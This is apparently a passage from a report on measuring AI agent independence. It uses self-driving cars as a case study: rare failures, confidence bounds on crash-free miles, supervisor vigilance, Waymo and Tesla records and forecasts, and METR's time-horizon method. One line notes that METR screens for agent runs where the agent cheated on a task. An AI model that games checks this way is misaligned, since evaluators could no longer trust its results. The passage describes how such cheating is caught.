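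Counting only active human time excludes the hours an agent works while its user is away, so the measure reflects independence that total elapsed time would not show. An agent that needs ten minutes of attention on a task that takes an hour by hand gives a sixfold speed-up. If it needs one minute, the speed-up is 60-fold, and if it needs none, the ratio has no finite value. Small errors in recording the human's time therefore matter more as the agent needs less help.

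Even a large gain in active time has more than one possible explanation. Fable 5 might have needed fewer corrections than Opus 4.6, or it might have needed just as much direction but let a skilled person try more ideas in the same number of hours. To tell these apart, a forecaster needs to know how far each model gets on the same script without help. Tests of agents working alone address that question more directly, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the unaided abilities of recent models are also becoming harder to measure.

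## Why supervised miles say little about rare failures

METR could test a coding agent without a developer by running it on copies of old tasks, where a failure harmed nobody. Carmakers have no equally safe way to test a car without a driver in real traffic, so much of their evidence comes from miles driven with a person ready to take over. Those miles show how a car handles ordinary driving. They are much less informative about the once-in-a-million-mile failures that determine whether the car can operate without that person.

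### The long tail

The *long tail* is the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. A roadworker waving traffic onto the hard shoulder may be one. The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks about another in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights. Each part of that scene is ordinary, but the combination is rare. Ten features of a scene with ten variants each make ten billion possible combinations.

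A car can handle nearly every mile and still fail too often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, puts the 2013 rates for human drivers in the US at 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car that handled 99.999% of miles would fail once every 100,000 miles. Someone who commutes 30 miles a day would see a failure about once in 13 years. But if every failure were a crash, the car would crash about five times as often as people do. To match the human death rate, it would have to drive about 99.999999% of miles without a death.

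Russell Ong, a product manager at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable with 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned the required figure is closer to 99.997%. Ong gave no unit, but if the figure is per mile, 99.997% would still mean a failure about every 33,000 miles.

How much testing helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018) considers a car that meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and undergoes a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles, the car meets each kind about ten times during testing, and engineers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles, the car meets only 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01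 million.

The test produces about 1,000 surprises in either case, so the failure rate can't distinguish the two, but the number of repeats can. About 900 of the surprises repeat an earlier one if there are 100 kinds, but only about 5 do if there are 100,000. A developer who keeps logging new kinds of surprise should therefore expect most of the danger to be still undiscovered. Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could fail when surprises have such a heavy tail of rare kinds. It is uncertain how closely real roads resemble the 100,000-kind case, and Koopman's slide labels the real world a "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

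Rare situations aren't always hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a system may correctly handle a rare case that never came up in development, while a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden is hard to detect however much data the system has. Some failures also happen in common situations. Tech Brew cites the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses.

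Rarity also makes learning slower. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in a direction averaged over many training examples. If only one example in a million bears on safety, the rest add only noise to that average. Liu and Feng (2022) show in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the variance can then be at least a million times what it would be if only the relevant examples were counted, so equal precision would take about a million times as much data. Their result assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, an assumption they think fits best at the start of training.

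### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close to ready. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described the long wait that followed as a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability, and "every single nine is the same amount of work."

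Taken literally, this means that

failure rate = 10^(−W/c)

where W is the work done so far and c is the work per nine. The first nine adds 90 percentage points of success and the fourth adds only 0.09, which is why the later nines barely changed the speed-up in the 60-minute example.

Whether each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and on whether work is measured in repairs or miles driven. Suppose a car has 50 kinds of failure that each occur once per 10,000 miles, 50 more that each occur once per 100,000 miles, another 50 once per million, and so on. Repairing the most common 50 cuts the failure rate tenfold, and so does repairing each later group. Every nine therefore takes 50 repairs, which fits Karpathy's rule. But to meet every kind of failure in a group at least once, the car must drive, on average, about 45,000 miles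 for the first group, 450,000 for the second and 4.5 million for the third. With a fixed fleet, each nine would take about ten times as long as the last, though a company whose fleet grows tenfold with each nine might experience the effort as constant.

Liu and Feng expect the cost of handling dangerous events to rise as the events become rarer, but they illustrate this with a sketched curve rather than measured costs. Costs could instead fall, because a better perception system might remove thousands of kinds of failure at once. Patel raised this possibility in the interview, suggesting that much of the decade went into building robust perception and enough common sense to understand somebody waving traffic aside, and that newer AI models get these abilities from general training. Karpathy was unsure how much of them models really get that way, since language models still have many gaps,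 but agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. Karpathy also thought that failures in production software can be very serious, which is also what slowed down self-driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

The march of nines is a rule of thumb based on an engineer's experience. Karpathy put the progress during his five years at Tesla at "maybe three nines or two nines", but didn't specify what the nines measured or how much work each took. At a rate of three nines every five years, four more would take less than seven years. At two nines every five years, they would take ten. The rule is a good reason not to mistake a successful demo for a nearly finished product, but it is too imprecise to predict when the product will be finished.

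### How many clean miles amount to proof

If a car fails λ times per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, the same rule that Lijo applied to checked tasks.

To show that a car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). Kalra and Paddock calculated this figure and the others below. The times in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

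| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

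A good car could easily fail even the test in the top row, which is the most lenient. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release. Miles accumulate much faster once a service is running. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts Waymo's total at over 200 million. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted in Waymo's June 2026 safety update, considers Waymo's mileage enough to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers. But for death rates, even 200 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million needed.

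The 3/n rule also assumes a constant failure rate, although developers keep changing the software and the roads it drives on. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety researchers, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because if the evidence would be insufficient even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

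The same contributor objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Suppose engineers had concluded that a car causes either a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers or three times as many, with both equally likely. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that the lower rate is correct would be 96%. Prior evidence can thus replace many miles of driving, but only if the engineers were right to rule out every rate in between.

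A clean record over few miles is compatible with a wide range of crash rates. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Even if "notable" covered every crash that matters, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be one per 127,000 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles on Kalra and Paddock's figures, so an average driver would have a 49% chance of an equally clean record. A calculation on the website Live in the Future, which uses a higher human crash rate, gives 35%. On this record, the robotaxis could be much safer than human drivers or could crash four times as often.

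By December Tesla was reporting more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari found it unclear whether that total included supervised ones.

### What the driver's presence hides

A supervised mile tests the car and the driver together. Drivers using Tesla's supervised system had covered 10 billion miles by May 2026, The Next Web reports, more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to estimate the death rate fairly precisely. Tesla's safety page gives one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles. If drivers prevent 90% of the major collisions the car would otherwise have, the car alone would have one every 530,000 miles, and if they prevent 99%, one every 53,000. Another 10 billion supervised miles would make the 5.3 million figure more precise but wouldn't show what share of collisions the drivers prevent.

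Counting interventions helps only partly, because we can't see what would have happened without them. When the commuter takes the wheel near the roadworks, the car might have been about to brake for the worker or about to hit them. Liu and Feng cite a rate of about one disengagement (a switch out of automated driving) per 50,000 miles for test cars in California in 2021. At that rate, the cars alone would have crashed more often than people do if more than about one in ten disengagements prevented a reportable crash, but far less often if only one in a hundred did.

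Drivers also choose when to engage the system, much as a developer chooses which tasks to give a coding agent. If a commuter switches it off when snow starts to fall, the supervised miles leave out the snowy part of the trip. The failure rate also depends on the mix of roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, cites company reports in which driving off the highway rose from 36% to 42% of supervised miles in about a year. Suppose a car fails once per million highway miles and ten times per million miles elsewhere. That shift would raise its overall failure rate by 13% with no change in the software.

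People also monitor automation less well as failures become rarer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who have seen the automation work well for a long time will not monitor it effectively. Requiring them to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

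A supervisor has to take over as well as watch. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs more skill than normal because something unusual has gone wrong. It also requires a sense of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to acquire that sense, whereas someone taking over from automation in an emergency has to act on minimal information. Strauch, in a later review also called *Ironies of Automation*, considers these problems still unresolved.

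If drivers become less vigilant as a car improves, the supervised crash rate can hide the car's progress as well as its danger. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver catches 99 of them, leaving one crash. A better version makes only ten, but its more relaxed driver catches nine, which again leaves one crash. A forecaster who looked only at crashes would miss the tenfold drop in errors, and one who took the supervised crash rate as the rate the car would have without a driver would think the better version ten times as safe as it is.

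### Recovering the missing outcomes

Developers can try to reconstruct what an intervention prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) analyses more than 6.1 million miles driven with and without trained operators on board. It reports every actual contact with another road user or object, as well as every contact in simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not switched off the automated driving. This improves on counting takeovers because it separates needless ones from those that prevented a collision. Its accuracy depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's behaviour, and Liu and Feng identify errors in modelling that behaviour as a source of gaps between simulation and reality. The method also cannot simulate close calls that the driver missed, because each simulation starts from an intervention.

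Developers can also estimate crash rates from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. If a car comes dangerously close to another vehicle once per 1,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those events ends in a crash, it crashes once per million miles. A developer would see about 30 near misses in 30,000 miles, but would need 3 million crash-free miles to show that the crash rate is no higher than one per million miles. The estimate from near misses is reliable only if the one-in-1,000 ratio is known and stays the same when the software changes. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, found that existing methods for predicting danger from a car's current situation tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss dangerous events.

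A graded measure of safety can also guide simulation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes scoring each simulated drive for safety and estimating how often the score would fall below a threshold in normal traffic. This avoids having to define correct driving in every case, such as whether a car may run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. But the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of traffic. If the designers left roadworkers out of the simulation, the estimate won't include failures to respond to them.

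The volume of supervised driving is most useful for discovering new situations. A situation that arises once per billion miles would occur about ten times in 10 billion miles, and engineers may learn of it when a driver takes over. In Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds of surprise, 10 billion miles would reveal about 10% of them, ten times as many as the original test.

A poor supervised record can rule out autonomy. As long as drivers prevent more crashes than they cause, a car would crash more often without them on the same roads, so if its supervised crash rate is already unacceptable, it still needs a driver. But a car with an excellent supervised rate may still be nowhere near ready to drive alone.

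## Driver assistance and driverless cars from early forecasts to 2026

Companies have tried two ways of developing driverless cars. Tesla sells driver assistance to the public and has kept improving it in the hope that drivers can eventually stop watching the road. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, designs its system to run without a driver and sells no assistance feature. Both companies now run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and Tesla began removing its safety monitors in January 2026. Large-scale service has taken both companies much longer than they forecast.

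### Why Google gave up highway assistance

Google originally considered selling an assistance feature for motorways. In the early 2010s its engineers lent experimental cars to about 100 employees from outside the project for daily use. Chris Urmson, who then led the project, described the trial in a 2015 TED talk. The volunteers had two hours of training and had to watch the road, because the car could still fail. They loved the car, but their behaviour in it alarmed the engineers. One volunteer, travelling at 65 miles an hour, turned round to get a laptop out of a bag, went back for a cable and plugged in a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or napped, and had struggled to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

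Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves, the problem Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. Google dropped the feature and worked only on cars that need no driver. Urmson said that hoping assistance would gradually turn into self-driving was like hoping to fly by getting better at jumping.

The trial supports the point about drivers, although it was informal and several carmakers have since added cameras that check where the driver is looking. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with jumping, because a car's software can improve even when its driver pays little attention.

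### A decade of forecasts

Most of the forecasts below came from people running the companies, who had inside knowledge but also had investors to impress.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Urmson's team aims to make sure that Urmson's 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo opened a public driverless service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
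| August 2016 | Ford will have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving partner, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft expects autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk expects a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
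| January 2018 | The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo plans to put up to 20,000 Jaguars into its driverless service within two years of production | Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars of all models in August 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk expects more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |

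The companies' forecasts were further off on scale than on the date of the first launch. Urmson was hoping for late 2019, and Waymo's public service began about a year later, but most of the United States still has no driverless taxis. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) describes a fleet about a fifth of the size Waymo planned for its Jaguars alone. Musk forecast a 2020 fleet more than 700 times the size of the Tesla fleet that Kothari reports six years later.

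Tesla's forecasts were also wrong when they looked only a few months ahead. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk's Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) reports that Musk expected Tesla's robotaxi service to reach about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators approved. By October, he had reduced this to eight to ten metro areas. In mid-December, Tesla still had staff on board in both areas where it carried passengers. Musk had also predicted 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but InsideEVs reported 44 active there in early 2026.

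Brooks, a prominent sceptic, had watched companies miss their dates, but he made the opposite error and forecast a date at least eight years too late.

Forecasts based on an existing driverless service were more accurate. In 2025, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo's weekly rides had grown from 10,000 to 250,000 in about two years, and calculated that they would reach a million by early 2026 if that growth continued. Fortune (2026) put the actual figure for February 2026 at more than 400,000. The projection was about 2.5 times the actual figure, a small error compared with that in Musk's forecast for 2020.

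A comparison of Waymo with Tesla also leaves out the companies that gave up. Cruise, owned by General Motors, shows that designing for driverless operation from the start does not guarantee success. It had about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023. That October, one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

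### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its safety site compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
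| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo weights the benchmarks towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The reduction was 96% at junctions but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which include cases where someone drives into the back of a Waymo. The Waymo can only partly prevent these by driving better.

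Waymo has an interest in these results, but an outside group found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The total reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where there was little data, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. They also depended on Waymo for the mileage, because companies have no duty to disclose it. No other company provided its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

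An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury than with human drivers. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they operate is therefore strong, but it doesn't show that they would do so on every road. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six events involving motorway construction zones, and in June it recalled its fleet of 3,871 fifth-generation cars. Some of its cars had driven onto closed slip roads or into closed lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The recall report published by NHTSA (2026) says this happened partly because the system failed to recognise the zones and partly because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

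Roadworks are common, yet every Waymo had the same fault in handling them. The company had to take the whole fleet off motorways until it had a fix, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure makes only one mistake. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman doubts such fixes and asks why earlier ones failed and whether the company's testing of them is credible.

### Tesla removes its monitors

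Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in a small part of Austin, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor. In January 2026 Musk called self-driving "essentially a solved problem", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), and Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January. Growth was slow at first, and when Texas began requiring companies to register driverless vehicles in May, Tesla had 42 and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

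In July, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, Fox Business reported. This was about 15% of the roughly 2.5 million paid miles Electrek gives for the whole service. By 20 August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 unsupervised miles in Austin, more than in the whole period up to the July announcement. Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week there from April to June, and Musk wrote that it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with an average from several months earlier. Nationally, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average of 3.9 million.

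It is hard to tell how safe Tesla's driverless cars are. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. Critics often compare such figures with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, but companies must also report minor contacts. IIHS judged that only 22% of the driverless-system crashes it examined would normally have been reported to the police. Its figures also imply that human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, twice the national rate.

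Tesla's total of 24 crashes is not enough to show whether its cars drive better or worse than people. If all 24 were serious enough to report, the rate would be 12 per million miles, three times that human rate. If only 22% were, it would be about 2.6 per million, a third below the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because regulators stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in 2025.

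Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals in its robotaxi form, had eight crashes in two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the four crashes in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

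Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), says the cars drove 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, and that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. Motorhead, however, finds that a driverless crash had put someone in hospital by September. Even one injury crash would be encouraging, since drivers who average nine over that distance would have one or none only about once in 800 times. This assumes Tesla's benchmark is right for the roads and hours it chose, and no outside group has yet checked that benchmark as IIHS checked Waymo's.

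### Remote staff

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo cannot determine which lane to take, it can stop and request help from a remote assistant, who may answer a question or suggest a path, but the car still does the driving. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of these assistants work overseas. In *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, Miller (2026) rejects some observers' view that this proved the cars were not really autonomous. Senator Ed Markey feared that hostile actors could take over an overseas centre and gain something close to a driver's control over thousands of vehicles, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026).

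Waymo's staffing figures put a limit on how much help the cars get. In February 2026 it said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, which were covering about 4 million miles a week. At 25 miles per hour, those miles take 160,000 hours of driving. Seventy people working around the clock provide about 11,800 hours, so even if they were never idle, they would spend only about four and a half minutes on each hour of driving. They could not be driving the cars most of the time. (The figure leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars.)

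An average of a few minutes can hide heavy dependence on people at particular moments. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for a person to confirm, and the surge in requests caused delays that left cars blocking traffic. On 4 July 2026, as Small reports, Waymo's cars blocked junctions again as crowds left a fireworks show, and some people were stuck behind them for more than three hours. A company that hires enough assistants for an ordinary hour may have far too few when hundreds of cars need help at once.

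Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since the monitors started to leave. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue without help. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Remote driving is a larger intervention than advice because a person drives the car for part of the trip.

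A Waymo trip is unsupervised unless the car requests help. If it does, the trip includes an intervention, but the car can wait for it. The service can therefore work with a less competent car than it would need without help, as long as the car detects in time that it needs help, which it failed to do in the construction zones.

### The "false summit" dispute

In August 2026, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai wrote in the last lesson of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), "Simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit." Thirumalai argues that a mature level 4 system has to be purpose-built and gain experience with no human in the car, because people and simulations may unconsciously smooth over situations that a car alone would have to handle. The post does not name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes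 a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads several of the lessons as aimed at Tesla, including those against relying on cameras alone and against using a single network to turn camera images directly into steering.

Waymo is Tesla's main competitor and would benefit if customers and regulators accepted this argument. Its own history also complicates the case against supervised miles, because they were evidently useful to Waymo. Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) announced that its cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads by October 2018. They drove mostly with test drivers, and Waymo did not yet have a public driverless service. However, those test drivers were trained staff supervising a system designed to work without them, whereas Tesla's product is designed to need supervision by its customers.

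The claim that driving without a human reveals new problems is plausible, as the construction zones and fireworks show. The stronger claim, that only a purpose-built system can achieve full autonomy, looks weaker after Tesla's progress in the autumn of 2026. A defender of Waymo could reply that Tesla has had to do more than improve its assistance feature, since its robotaxis use modified software, stay within chosen areas and sometimes need a remote driver. The word "mature" is also so vague that almost no number of Tesla miles could disprove the stronger claim.

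Karpathy, who is not neutral either after five years at Tesla, thinks its approach will be easier to expand. The two companies differ in their sensors, maps and software as well as their starting points, so even a clear winner would not show that starting from driver assistance was the reason.

### How well Tesla's supervised record predicted the outcome

Tesla's supervised mileage poorly predicted when its cars could operate without a driver. According to Kothari, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers had driven close to 10 billion supervised miles by April 2026. That was about 500 times Waymo's early 2020 mileage, but Tesla's robotaxi service was much smaller than Waymo's, with 42 vehicles registered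 in Texas a month later.

A forecaster relying on the crash rate of Tesla's supervised cars would have expected driverless cars far too early. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for its assistance features in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its driverless robotaxis have had reported crashes about 80 times as often. Much of that gap may exist because the assistance figure covers easier roads and uses a narrower definition of a crash, but drivers' corrections also contribute to it, and nobody outside Tesla can separate these effects.

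Intervention rates suggested that Tesla's system was still far less reliable than human drivers. Just after Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Fortune (2025) described a volunteer tracker that recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in customers' cars. If each disengagement had prevented a crash, the system would have needed to improve about a thousandfold to match human drivers, or three "nines" of reliability at tenfold each. Karpathy recalls Tesla gaining two or three nines in five years. At that pace, matching human drivers would have taken until 2030 or later, but Tesla started removing safety monitors from its robotaxis seven months after the launch.

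A forecaster could have used Tesla's supervised record to justify almost any launch date for driverless service. The intervention rate made that service look further off than it was, partly because many critical disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and partly because Tesla did not need its cars to work everywhere. It chose a small area and modified the software. The date also depended on how much risk Tesla would accept and which regulators would let it operate. Tesla still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, and Kothari notes that most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

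Evidence from conditions closer to driverless service was more useful for predicting its crash rate. EVXL reports that the Austin fleet had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with monitors, or one per 57,000 miles. That is not far from the later rate without monitors, one per 80,000 miles. The similarity could be partly luck, because the monitors may have prevented some crashes and the software changed between the two periods.

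Once Tesla had driven some unsupervised miles, their growth predicted later totals fairly well. The total rose from 380,000 in late July to 1 million in early September and 3.1 million in mid-October, roughly tripling every six weeks. At that pace, it would reach about 10 million by the start of December. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but if that figure includes supervised miles, growth had slowed.

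### Where driving differs from office work

Removing the supervisor is unusually hard in driving, so a forecaster who applied driving's delays directly to office work would probably be too pessimistic about many tasks. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said there is no way to "hit refresh" when AI controls something physical. The shop's coding agent can run a test, see it fail and try again, and if a bad change gets through, a developer can often restore the previous version. A car that injures someone at a junction cannot undo the injury or try the junction again.

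Legal responsibility also shifts abruptly when a car no longer has a driver. Tesla's customers remain responsible for a car they are supervising, but without a driver, the company has no one at the wheel to share the blame. Most US states apply strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product no matter how careful it was. A company that sells a coding tool usually leaves its customers responsible for what they release.

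A company that can pay for its crashes may still not be allowed to run the service. Suppose a taxi driver costs $1 a mile and each crash costs the company $200,000. Removing the driver would save money as long as the cars crashed less than once every 200,000 miles, which is two and a half times the national rate for human drivers. Regulators and passengers are unlikely to accept that crash rate. Fortune's February report cites evidence that people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers, and Cruise lost its California permits after a single terrible crash. In a routine office task, by contrast, the firm that bears the loss can often decide what failure rate to accept.

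Driverless cars also take longer to roll out than software. Waymo took about a year to grow from 2,000 cars to nearly 4,000, and each new city requires depots, permits and local testing. A software company can give a new agent to all its customers in a day. Office work may therefore have no equivalent of the long gap between the first driverless taxi and a large fleet.

Some software failures, such as a leak of personal data, are as irreversible as a crash, and the driving record is a better guide to those. Driving errors are also easier to measure than most office errors, because collisions are hard to miss, companies have to report them, and there are decades of human crash rates for comparison. Few firms know how often their staff put a wrong figure in a financial brief, so a firm that lets an AI write the briefs unchecked may have no human error rate to compare with the AI's.

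## How time horizons measure what agents finish alone

METR has measured what AI agents can do without help by having agents and skilled people attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. This gives the agents' unassisted success rate, which trials of assisted work don't measure. METR summarises each agent's results as a time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

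### From human times to a curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

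The agent then attempts each task six times. A program called a scaffold gives the model its tools and passes information between them. The agent can take many steps before it finishes or reaches a limit. Each task has clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0% and 100%, to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

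p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same amount, 2^b.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, a drop of more than four fifths. For the curve to pass through both points, (25/137)^b must equal 0.25, so b is about 0.81. The formula then predicts that GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

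The logistic shape is a modeling choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, uses the curve for convenience, not as an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. The paper also fits an alternative curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time a problem takes humans. This curve ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of similar size.

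### Why horizons are closer to autonomy than speed-ups are

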